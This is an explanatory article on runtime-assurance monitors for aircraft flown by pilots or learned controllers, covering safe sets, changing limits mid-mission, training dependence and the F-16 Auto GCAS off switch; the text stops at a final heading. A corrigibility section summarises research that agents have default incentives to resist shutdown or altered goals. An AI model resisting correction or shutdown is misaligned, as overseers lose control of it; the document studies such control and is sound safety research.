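# Who can change the rules of a runtime-assurance monitor during a military mission

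## What a runtime-assurance monitor is and how its rules can change

A runtime-assurance monitor is a trusted program that watches an aircraft and replaces or modifies commands that would make it unsafe. The commands come from a primary controller, which can be a human pilot, conventional software or a neural network trained to fly. The monitor's rule set contains limits on such things as height, speed and distance from other aircraft. It also specifies each limit's numerical value, its priority and the conditions under which it is active. Cars, walking robots and spacecraft use the same arrangement, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as becoming the dominant way to keep autonomous systems safe.

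People choose the monitor's limits before take-off. During a military mission, a limit may be too loose for the weather or too tight for the task. Whether anyone can correct the aircraft then depends largely on who can change the rules.

### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Aviation authorities approve flight software based on evidence that the manufacturer produces before the aircraft flies. Engineers call this design-time assurance. The manufacturer writes down what the software must do, traces each requirement to the code that meets it, shows that the code does nothing else, and tests the result. Engineers can trace little in a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

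ASTM International, a standards body, wrote its runtime-assurance standard F3269 to address this difficulty. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) reprints the wording of the 2017 edition alongside the text that replaced it. The 2017 wording treats such functions as too hard to verify by conventional methods. The obstacles include writing the requirements, ruling out unintended functions and devising the test cases. Sometimes the only obstacle is cost, which is among the reasons for forgoing a guarantee given in *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were drafting the second edition.

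Researchers have proved some neural controllers safe, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. *GURU* (2026) notes that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for learned components.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture leaves the learned controller unverified and relies on proofs about the simpler parts around it. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. A switch passes control from the unverified primary controller to a verified backup controller whenever the aircraft nears a limit. The proof covers only the switch and the backup, so it gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex,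 and engineers need not repeat it when they update the primary controller.

Hobbs and colleagues divide the design into a primary controller, a boundary monitor, decision logic and a backup controller. In each cycle, sensors report the aircraft's state, such as its position, speed and attitude. The primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller computes its own at the same time so that one is always ready. The boundary monitor tests whether the aircraft is about to break a limit, for instance by projecting its path and checking whether it meets the ground. The decision logic then sends one of the two commands to the aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of F3269, adds an input manager that screens the data before the boundary monitor acts on it, for example by marking a compass reading of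 400 degrees as invalid.

The monitor does not check the aircraft between tests, so the interval between them matters. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover at NASA to show that a Simplex design stays safe, treating the learned controller as a black box. One of their examples is a drone that follows another and brakes when it gets too close. The proof works only if the interval between tests is no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum to its minimum speed, a requirement the researchers discovered while doing the proof. Anyone who changes the separation limit, the braking performance or the sampling rate therefore has to consider the other two.

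Sources disagree about how much ordinary scrutiny a primary controller still needs when it has a monitor. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance, but warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor primary controller. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), which gives NASA's preliminary recommendations, is stricter. It keeps every assurance obligation on the primary controller, because hazards can emerge from interactions between parts, and adds that machine learning raises assurance problems that a monitor does not solve.

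### Constraint set and safe set

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set contains only those states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, where the only rule is not to hit the wall. The car is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

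If the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, a car at distance *d* and speed *v* is in the safe set when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles an hour needs about 125 metres to stop. In the general definition, each rule is a function φ of the aircraft's state *x* that must not fall below zero, and the constraint set is all *x* for which every φ(*x*) ≥ 0. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the aircraft never leaves once it is inside.

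The size of a safe set depends on which controller has to rescue the aircraft. In a Simplex design this is the backup controller, so the monitor must step in while the backup manoeuvre can still succeed. Designers can work out the boundary in advance as a formula, or they can have the monitor repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight and check where it ends. Simulation adapts more easily to changed circumstances, since engineers can update its parameters without computing a new safe set. However, it relies on accurate forecasts, which get worse the further ahead the monitor looks.

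ASTM uses two limits. The outer limit is the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never exceed; if it does, the monitor has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the backup controller takes over. "Changing a limit" can mean changing either one. Moving the threshold closer to the bounds leaves less room for the recovery, while widening the bounds changes what counts as safe.

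### Latched monitors and monitors that blend

Monitors differ in when they return control from the backup controller to the primary controller. An unlatched monitor returns it as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set. If the primary controller then resumes its original course, the two may trade control rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in command until a release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of such conditions: a fixed time on the backup manoeuvre, a particular configuration of the aircraft, or a human operator who assesses the problem and hands control back. Some latched monitors require a computer reset under human supervision. The release condition is therefore one way a person can hold authority over the monitor. The 2017 text of ASTM's standard also allowed for a terminal recovery, in which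 the backup controller stays in command until the flight ends.

Some monitors blend rather than switch, gradually adjusting the primary controller's command as the aircraft nears the boundary. In the most developed version, active set invariance filtering, the monitor computes which commands are safe at that moment and selects the one closest to the primary controller's command. In the car example, a blending monitor would slow the car earlier and more gently than a switching monitor, which does not intervene until it brakes hard. Blending avoids chattering but needs more computation. It is not a Simplex architecture in the strict sense, because the primary controller's command still affects what the aircraft does.

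### What can change, and who might change it

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft. The other figures in this table are illustrative.

| Change | Effect on the 30-metre rule |
|---|---|
| Tighten | The wingman must now keep 50 metres away. |
| Relax | The wingman may now close to 15 metres. |
| Disengage | The monitor stops enforcing any distance. |
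| Reorder priorities | A no-fly zone, which used to yield to the 30-metre rule, now takes precedence over it. |
| Replace the software | A new version of the monitor brings different rules or a different backup manoeuvre. |

Priorities matter because an aircraft can be about to break two rules at once. ASTM therefore requires an arbitrator where several monitoring functions may conflict, and a priority scheme where several recoveries are available. The software is normally replaced on the ground. The second edition of the standard makes it easier to upgrade the primary controller after certification, but the monitor's usefulness depends on the evidence behind it, so new monitor software needs new evidence.

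Some limits also change automatically. For example, a threshold may depend on airspeed, so the monitor recalculates it many times a minute. This is not a rule change in the sense used here, because the designer fixed the formula in advance and nobody in the mission decided to change it.

Disengaging the monitor is also easy to confuse with disengaging the primary controller, but the effects are opposite. A pilot who disconnects a learned autopilot stops it from flying the aircraft, while one who switches off the monitor lets the autopilot fly with fewer restrictions.

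Several people might have some authority over a monitor's rules. The manufacturer writes the rule set and the software. The airworthiness authority approves the design and its operating limits before flight. A pilot may have a switch or selector in the cockpit, as on the F-16, where the pilot can turn off the ground-collision monitor Auto GCAS. A pilot with such a switch may not have permission to use it. A test aircraft may carry a safety pilot, who can take control from the software at any time. On an uncrewed aircraft, a ground operator may be able to send changes over a radio link. A commander can order any of these pilots or operators to act, and may be the one entitled to accept the risk, without having access to the controls.

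### Correction without resistance

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI safety research in a paper for a 2015 workshop. The paper's abstract appears in *New paper* (2014), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though a rational agent has a default incentive to resist being shut down or having its preferences altered. Nayebi (2026) restates their conditions, the first of which is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2019) gives a definition that fits aircraft well, in which a corrigible agent does not resist when authorised parties change its initial goals and constraints.

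*Corrigibility Transformation* argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes, because the agent will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off. A rule-based monitor has no such reason. It compares numbers, and if an authorised person changes a limit from 30 metres to 15, it enforces 15. It can still be impossible to correct in practice if the only person with authority to relax a limit is asleep on another continent, the cockpit has no control for that limit, or the radio link is down.

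The learned controller is even harder to correct during a flight. To remove a fault, engineers need data that show it, many rounds of training, and fresh tests to check that the new version has not acquired a different fault. None of this is practical during a mission. Some controllers do learn in the air. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot that improves as it flies, and an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from its designers' model. But neither description includes a way for a person to teach the controller a new prohibition mid-flight. In both examples, a person has to take over instead. The pilot disengages the autopilot or grabs the yoke, and the experimental aircraft has a safety pilot as a last resort. An operator can also send a new heading or waypoint, which redirects the aircraft but does not change the learned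 behaviour. The rule set and the off switch therefore remain the main means of correction.

### What the ASTM standard and NASA's guidance provide

Under the ASTM standard, the designer sets the predefined bounds and the trigger threshold. Both may be static or dynamic, and both are "determined during design". The switch may accept its selection only from the monitor, so an operator cannot command it directly. However, the standard expressly allows a human to serve as the primary controller or as the backup.

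The standard's numbered requirements neither permit nor forbid anyone to alter a limit or disable the monitor in operation. They do restrict what a change could achieve, because the designer must confine the system to its computed coverage. This is the set of conditions for which engineers have assured both a monitor that detects trouble and a recovery that works. An operator who relaxed a limit beyond that coverage would take the aircraft outside the standard. Under the standard, approval comes from civil aviation authorities, and the requirements give military commanders no role.

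Brat and Pai also wrote for civil aviation, and their recommendations include no rule on who may change the monitor or switch it off. The closest is a property they call security integrity, which means that the monitor contains no "improper alterations", but they do not define a proper alteration. They recommend that the system record monitoring data for analysis after the flight, but do not ask for a log of changes to the rules. Among the unfinished work, they list the use of runtime assurance under complex mode-switching rules that could defeat both the monitoring and the backup. A cockpit selector that relaxes a limit in one position and disengages it in another would seem to raise that problem.

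## What moving a limit in flight does to the safety guarantee

A monitor's safety guarantee is a proof about one rule set, one mathematical model of the aircraft and one backup manoeuvre. If anyone changes one of these, the proof may no longer apply. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

An aircraft can slightly exceed a monitor's limit even when nobody changes the rules. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a blending monitor flown on a modified F-16, whose assurances are "predicated on the choice of model". The model assumes that the aircraft responds to a command with a simple lag. With a load limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity), the monitor never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft still exceeded the limit by fractions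 of a g because its actuators behave in a more complicated way. A margin below the true limit would absorb such errors, but an operator who relaxes the limit in flight may unknowingly use up that margin.

### Combining rules

Singletary and colleagues write each rule's function as hᵢ(*x*), which again must not fall below zero, and combine all the rules into one safety function by taking the smallest value:

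h(*x*) = min hᵢ(*x*)

Because h(*x*) is the aircraft's smallest margin to any limit, the aircraft is in the constraint set exactly when h(*x*) ≥ 0. An aircraft at 21,000 feet with a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet has margins of 2,300 and 1,700 feet, so h is 1,700. If someone adds a second ceiling at 20,000 feet, h drops to −1,000 and the aircraft is outside the constraint set, even though its altitude hasn't changed.

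Adding a rule includes one more number in the minimum, which can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. The constraint set therefore shrinks or stays the same. Tightening a rule has the same effect because it is equivalent to adding a stricter rule beside the old one.

Rules that are reasonable on their own can also conflict, leaving the monitor with no permissible command. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, encountered this with a simulated inspection satellite whose rules included pointing its antenna at a ground station, keeping its battery charged and avoiding overheating. They gave the low-priority rules a slack variable, an amount by which the monitor may break the rule. Using slack carries such a heavy penalty (they suggest a weight of around 10¹²) that the monitor does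 so only when it can't satisfy every rule. At least one rule must have no slack. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rules the monitor may break, and anyone who adds a rule in flight has to make that decision for the new rule too.

### A worked example with a geofence

A geofence is a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second straight at a geofence 5 km ahead, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn at constant speed. Singletary and colleagues give the radius of such a turn as *V*²/(*g*·tan θ), where *V* is the speed and θ the bank angle. The load factor *n*, which is the number of g in the turn, is 1/cos θ. Putting the two together gives

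*R* = *V*²/(*g*·√(*n*² − 1))

An aircraft flying head-on at a straight fence needs one turn radius of room, because after a quarter turn it is flying parallel to the fence.

| Load limit | Turn radius | Fence 5 km ahead | Fence 2 km ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | about 2,350 m | stays inside, 2,650 m to spare | crosses by about 350 m |
| 4 g | about 1,050 m | stays inside, 3,950 m to spare | stays inside, 950 m to spare |

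If an operator moves the fence 3 km closer, an aircraft limited to 2 g will cross it even if the monitor commands the tightest turn allowed. At 4 g it can stay inside. Tightening one rule can therefore require relaxing another. Here, raising the load limit to about 2.3 g would be just enough. Slowing to about 184 metres per second would also keep the aircraft inside at 2 g, but only if the monitor can control airspeed, which Guardrails did not. These figures ignore the time the aircraft needs to roll into the turn, during which it flies up to 200 metres closer to the fence each second.

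The order of the two changes matters. If the new fence arrives first, the aircraft is outside its safe set until the new load limit follows, and at 200 metres per second it covers its 950 metres in less than five seconds. Different people may also have authority over the two rules, because a geofence may protect someone else's airspace, while a load limit protects the airframe or a pilot who could lose consciousness.

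### Gradual changes and sudden ones

Much of the mathematics of changing limits concerns control barrier functions. A barrier function is positive inside the safe set, and the aircraft must always have some command that stops it from falling too fast. Far from the boundary it may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. When the limit itself moves, its speed enters the condition as well. In the form given in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026), some available command must satisfy

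(change in h from the aircraft's motion) + (change in h from the limit's motion) ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. A fence that advances at 50 metres per second shows why the second term matters. An aircraft that has turned parallel to a stationary fence is safe, but an advancing fence will catch it. At 200 metres per second it has to turn about 15 degrees further, so that it moves away as fast as the fence approaches.

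Barrier functions are normally built for one fixed constraint. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) points out that the function must then be recomputed whenever the constraint changes, which is usually computationally demanding. The paper proposes a way to build functions that tolerate changes within bounds the designer picks beforehand. One example is a vehicle that can't stop because it has a minimum speed, like a fixed-wing aircraft. It can always drive in a circle, so it is safe, whichever way it faces, at any point farther from an obstacle than two turn radii plus a small margin. For the aircraft above, two radii are 4.7 km at 2 g and 2.1 km at 4 g.

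*On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) sets out how a safety limit may change over time. It writes the function as *b*(*x*) + λ(*t*), where *b* is fixed and λ is an allowance that loosens the limit as it grows. The allowance may jump upwards at any moment, because every state in the old safe set is also in the new one, but it may decrease only gradually, at a rate that depends on α. These rules hold only while λ stays between zero and a maximum that the designer fixed in advance. Both papers test their methods in simulation. As far as Wiltz and Dimarogonas know, the general problem of constraints that vary over time remains open.

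The sudden 3 km move of the geofence is a downward jump, so this theory does not cover it. Whether the aircraft survives the move depends on where it is at that moment.

### Testing a new limit before accepting it

A monitor could check where the aircraft stands relative to a proposed limit before enforcing it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar design for commands. Its decision module always stores one sequence of commands that it has checked to be safe indefinitely, and replaces it only if a new sequence passes the same check in time. Because the aircraft also starts with a safe sequence, it remains safe even if both the primary and backup controllers are faulty. In one simulation, neural networks flying a group of F-16s unsupervised caused a collision. With the decision module in place,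 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

Mehmood and colleagues did not apply the method to rule changes, but the logic carries over:

1. The monitor receives the whole proposed rule set, so that it can judge the fence and the load limit together.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state under the new rules.
3. It checks that the simulated path breaks none of them and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain, such as a circle inside the fence.
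4. If the path passes, the monitor adopts the new rules. Otherwise it keeps the old ones and tells the operator which rule failed.

In the geofence example, the monitor would refuse the new fence at 2 g and accept it together with a 4 g limit.

The third step has to look beyond the next few seconds. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a popular kind of monitor, which leaves the untrusted controller in command as long as it predicts no violation in the near future, does not guarantee safety. By the time it switches, inertia may have made the violation unavoidable. Suppose the fence is 2 km away, the limit is 4 g, and the monitor only checks that five more seconds of straight flight break no rule. The check passes, but after those five seconds the aircraft is 1,000 metres from the fence and needs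 1,050 metres to turn.

A test for rule changes can also be too strict. Mehmood and colleagues observe that a decision module that rejects everything is perfectly safe, so they add a requirement that a well-behaved controller should keep command. The equivalent for rule changes would be to require the monitor to accept every change the aircraft can survive. Without that requirement, the test can block corrections.

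Refusing the change also has drawbacks. If the operator moved the fence because another aircraft has entered the area, keeping the old one isn't safe in any ordinary sense. The monitor could start turning the aircraft at once and adopt the new fence as soon as the aircraft is in the new safe set, or it could allow some slack in the load limit. Either may be better than a plain refusal, but the designer has to choose between them before the flight.

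### Safe sets computed before or during flight

The test is easiest to build into a monitor that already simulates its backup manoeuvre in flight. Singletary and colleagues define the safe set of such a monitor through the function

h_safe(*x*) = min { h_refuge(*x* at time *T*), smallest h(*x* at time *t*) for *t* from 0 to *T* }

The states on the right are those the model predicts if the backup manoeuvre starts now. The aircraft is in the safe set if its predicted path satisfies every rule for *T* seconds and then reaches a refuge, a smaller set of states where the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. When someone moves the fence, *h* changes, and the next simulation uses the new *h*.

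A new load limit changes the backup manoeuvre itself, because the monitor caps the load in its own turns. A new rule can also invalidate the refuge, which Guardrails defines as the set of states in which the aircraft has completed a 180-degree turn. This works for a single fence because the aircraft then flies away from it. If an operator adds a second fence behind the aircraft, turning away from the first sends the aircraft towards the second. The monitor might manage another turn in time, but the original proof no longer guarantees it.

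If engineers compute the safe set before flight, they can examine it on the ground, and the monitor only has to evaluate a formula in flight. But the computation grows very rapidly with the number of variables in the model, and even the simplified Guardrails model has eight. Hobbs and colleagues add that the resulting sets may be much smaller than necessary, and the monitor would then intervene too early. If the rules change, engineers have to start again, unless the designers built in an allowance of the kind Wiltz and Dimarogonas describe.

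Designers can combine the two methods. Computing a larger refuge on the ground shortens the simulation the monitor has to run in flight, which reduces the effect of forecasting errors. But the refuge then depends more heavily on rules someone might want to change.

### Relaxing a limit and restoring it

Relaxing a limit is mathematically easier than tightening it, because an aircraft that obeyed the old limit also obeys the looser one. The monitor can still work correctly, but its guarantee gives less protection. For example, if the load limit was there to protect wings that fail at 7 g, a monitor set to 9 g can keep the aircraft below 9 g and still let the wings fail.

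Relaxing a limit can also allow the aircraft into conditions that the model describes badly. A level turn at 2 g needs a bank of 60 degrees, and one at 4 g needs about 75. Singletary and colleagues left airspeed out of their control model, and in some of their tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. They suggest further limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) to prevent this. An engineer would want to know how accurate the model is at 4 g before letting anyone select that limit.

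Restoring the old limit is harder because it means tightening the current one. If an operator moves the fence 3 km outwards and the aircraft flies 1 km past the old line, putting the fence back immediately places the aircraft in breach. Switching a monitor back on raises the same problem, since the aircraft may by then be in a state from which no backup manoeuvre can save it. Anyone authorised to relax a limit temporarily therefore needs a way to bring the aircraft back within the old limit before restoring it.

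### Learned controllers that depend on the monitor

If the monitor is switched off, a neural network controller that trained with it running may never have learned to stay within the limits by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software (an agent) learns by trial and error from rewards, to train 880 agents in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the type of monitor, the learning algorithm and the way training treated the monitor's interventions, then ran each trained agent 100 times, with the monitor on and with it off.

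The table gives average success rates for one learning algorithm and a monitor that simulates its backup manoeuvre. "Penalty" means the agent lost reward whenever the monitor stepped in.

| Task and training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum, penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking, penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 |
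| 3D docking, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking, penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor. Within a single configuration, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely, but it still occurred in two-dimensional docking. The worst results came from a method that recorded the monitor's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the monitor on, but it corrected them about 28 times per run. With the monitor off, they lasted 65 steps on average.

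Success rates can hide the problem. In tests of a different monitor, whose safe set the researchers had defined in advance, agents trained with the monitor but without a penalty docked successfully in 85% of two-dimensional runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But with the monitor off, they broke a safety rule at about 155 time steps per run, compared with roughly one for agents trained with a penalty. The monitor isn't the only cause, since agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke the rules about as often.

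In later work, the monitor also affected what an agent learned. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers disabled the monitor and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated quadrotor, which also strayed further from its target state. They removed the override and the penalty together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

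All of these are small simulated tasks, and a fighter's controller may behave differently. But because results varied between seeds, engineers cannot infer from the training method whether a particular controller can do without its monitor. They have to test that controller with the monitor off. They probably have to test it with relaxed limits too, although Hamilton and colleagues compared only on and off. An agent that has learned to rely on a fence 5 km away may behave unexpectedly when the fence is 8 km away.

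### Menus of settings verified in advance

A designer can avoid many of these difficulties by offering a few complete rule sets, each verified before flight with its own model and backup manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, for example, has a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

A menu of preset combinations leaves fewer cases to verify. Five limits with three possible values each make 243 combinations, and limits that an operator can set to any number make infinitely many. A menu of four settings needs four proofs, plus a check on the twelve possible switches between them. The designer can also keep interdependent rules together, for example by offering the close geofence only with the 4 g limit. Hobbs and colleagues argue similarly for using a few predefined backup manoeuvres, because engineers can verify them in advance, the aircraft has less to compute in flight, and operators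 find them easier to understand and trust.

Choosing from a menu of settings still requires an acceptance test. Each setting may be safe in itself, but the aircraft can be outside that setting's safe set when someone selects it. If the safe sets are nested, so that each looser one contains all the stricter ones, the monitor can accept any move to a looser setting at once and needs to test only moves to a stricter one.

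With the shiftable functions of Wiltz and Dimarogonas, an operator could set a limit to any value in the range covered by the designer's proof, provided that any tightening is slow enough. This gives the operator more choice than a menu of preset limits, but less than free adjustment. It works for moving a whole limit in or out, but not for adding an entirely new rule.

A menu's drawback is that it contains only the settings engineers foresaw. The aircraft in the example needs 2.3 g, but the menu offers only 2 or 4, and a no-fly zone may appear where no setting has a fence. Free adjustment with an in-flight test would handle both cases better, but its safety would depend on a simulation that nobody has reviewed for that particular case. A menu also lets engineers fly a learned primary controller with every setting before the mission, including the one that turns the monitor off.

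## Auto GCAS on the F-16: a pilot who can switch the monitor off

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor that takes control of an F-16 and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in autumn 2014. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that its primary controller is a human pilot and that the system contains no machine learning. Auto GCAS is therefore a precedent for monitors over learned controllers, not an example of one. Hobbs and Li treat the pilot as a black box, whose reasoning engineers cannot inspect, and the monitor as a white box, whose workings they know completely. The comparison holds in this respect, because a neural network would take the pilot's place as the black box.

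Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented, overloaded or staring at a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### How the system predicts a collision and recovers

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a description by one of the developers, the software uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. It compares that path with the terrain ahead, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the monitor rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground and then returns control to the pilot, which makes it a latched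 monitor with a very short latch.

The F-16 version has only this one predefined manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues note that pilots already knew it from training. Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, chooses among nine manoeuvres.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, called "two recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS started its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. The episode took just under 30 seconds. Fighter Sweep notes that most pilots who black out are incapacitated for far longer than the roughly 15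 seconds a fighter needs to fall from that height.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers ranked their requirements in that order, with the system's purpose last. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this looks backwards but report that it was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

"Do no harm" covers damage the monitor could cause. If the inertial navigation system fails, for example, a monitor using its data might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid a recovery whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. They also forbid one during aerial refuelling, at an excessive angle of attack, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre, in which case the system must warn the pilot.

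The "do not interfere" rule protects the mission. Auto GCAS must not trigger a recovery during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to fly towards the ground, and its terrain data must be accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries.

The ranking matters when requirements conflict. If the navigation system fails while the aircraft is diving toward a hillside, the monitor has to stay passive. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions so that it would not cause any.

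### What the pilot can and cannot change

The same requirements give the pilot four powers over the monitor.

| The pilot can | Ranked under | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt a recovery | Do no harm | The pilot takes the controls back in the middle of the manoeuvre. |
| Start a recovery | Do no harm | The monitor flies its manoeuvre before it has predicted a collision. |
| Select the protection level | Do not interfere | The safety buffers grow or shrink. |
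| Turn the system off | Do not interfere | The monitor stops protecting the aircraft. |

Starting a recovery by hand could help a pilot who realises he no longer knows which way is up. It is the only one of these powers that gives the monitor more control.

Auto GCAS has two protection levels. "Norm" has buffers large enough for most flying. "Min" makes them as small as possible so that a pilot can fly low through valleys without constant interruptions, but it gives less protection. Selecting "min" relaxes the trigger threshold without changing the outer limit, which is the ground itself. The two levels are a small example of the pre-verified menus described earlier.

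Hobbs and colleagues list no requirement that lets the pilot enter his own buffer height, change the 5 g pull, correct the terrain map or force a recovery after a subsystem failure. Engineers settle those matters on the ground. The listed requirements also don't include a squadron or commander who could order the pilot to leave the system on. The system must record data about every automatic recovery, but no listed requirement makes it record when a pilot switches it off.

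### The 1.5-second criterion

A monitor that pulls up too early interrupts an attack or a low pass that the pilot has under control. The designers wanted a recovery to start only after an alert pilot would have acted, so they had to find out when such a pilot would act.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The researchers measured the results in "time available", which is how many seconds the pilot could still wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the pilots' choices, they derived a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available than that does not count as a nuisance.

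A simple calculation shows how little room this leaves. An aircraft diving at an angle γ and pulling *n* g at constant speed *V* loses a height of

*H* = (*V*²/*g*)·ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

before it is level. The table applies this to a 5 g pull at 200 metres per second. It ignores the safety buffers and the time the aircraft needs to roll upright and build up the load, so the real heights would be greater.

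| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of diving | The recovery should start between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 130 m | 150 m | 280 m and 130 m |
| 45° | 290 m | 210 m | 500 m and 290 m |
| 60° | 480 m | 260 m | 740 m and 480 m |

The aircraft hits the ground if the value is below the lower figure, and the recovery is a nuisance by the pilots' own standard if the value is above the higher one. The gap between the two figures has to cover any buffer and any error in the terrain map, the measured position or the performance model.

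Designers set such a window according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens for no reason delays the passenger by a few seconds, so its designers tolerate many false alarms to avoid crushing anyone. An unnecessary 5 g pull-up can ruin a mission, so the designers of Auto GCAS tolerated very few false alarms.

The criterion was based on pilots' comfort, though. A learned controller has no comfort threshold, so an engineer would have to identify needless interruptions by measuring something else, such as how often the controller would have recovered without help.

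### Did the off switch make pilots trust the system?

Pilots did not want Auto GCAS at first. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, says in *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022) that they disliked having a computer fly their aircraft, but over 18 years came to say that a dead friend would probably be alive if he'd had the system. Hobbs and colleagues cite psychologists who studied this change and found that the ability to turn the system off was an important source of trust.

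It is hard to know how much of the change in pilots' trust came from the switch, because other things could also have contributed. The manoeuvre was familiar, the display showed pilots what the system was doing, and test pilots trusted it more once they knew that it was 98% reliable. Air Combat Command counts 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, and pilots later heard about colleagues the system had saved. The finding on trust is evidence about pilots' attitudes and doesn't compare pilots who have the switch with pilots who don't, so it can't isolate the switch's effect. It does make it plausible that a fleet without the switch would have resisted the system for longer.

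One pilot in the same research said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Hobbs and Li connect this to a general tendency to expect machines to be perfect and to lose confidence in them quickly after a mistake. Being able to switch the monitor off helps pilots accept it, but also makes it easy for them to stop using it. Researchers from California State University, NASA and the Air Force, whom Cremedas quotes, found that Auto GCAS suited pilot culture, but they wanted more research on whether that culture or operational demands might lead pilots to misuse the system or abandon it.

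### Aircraft and pilots saved

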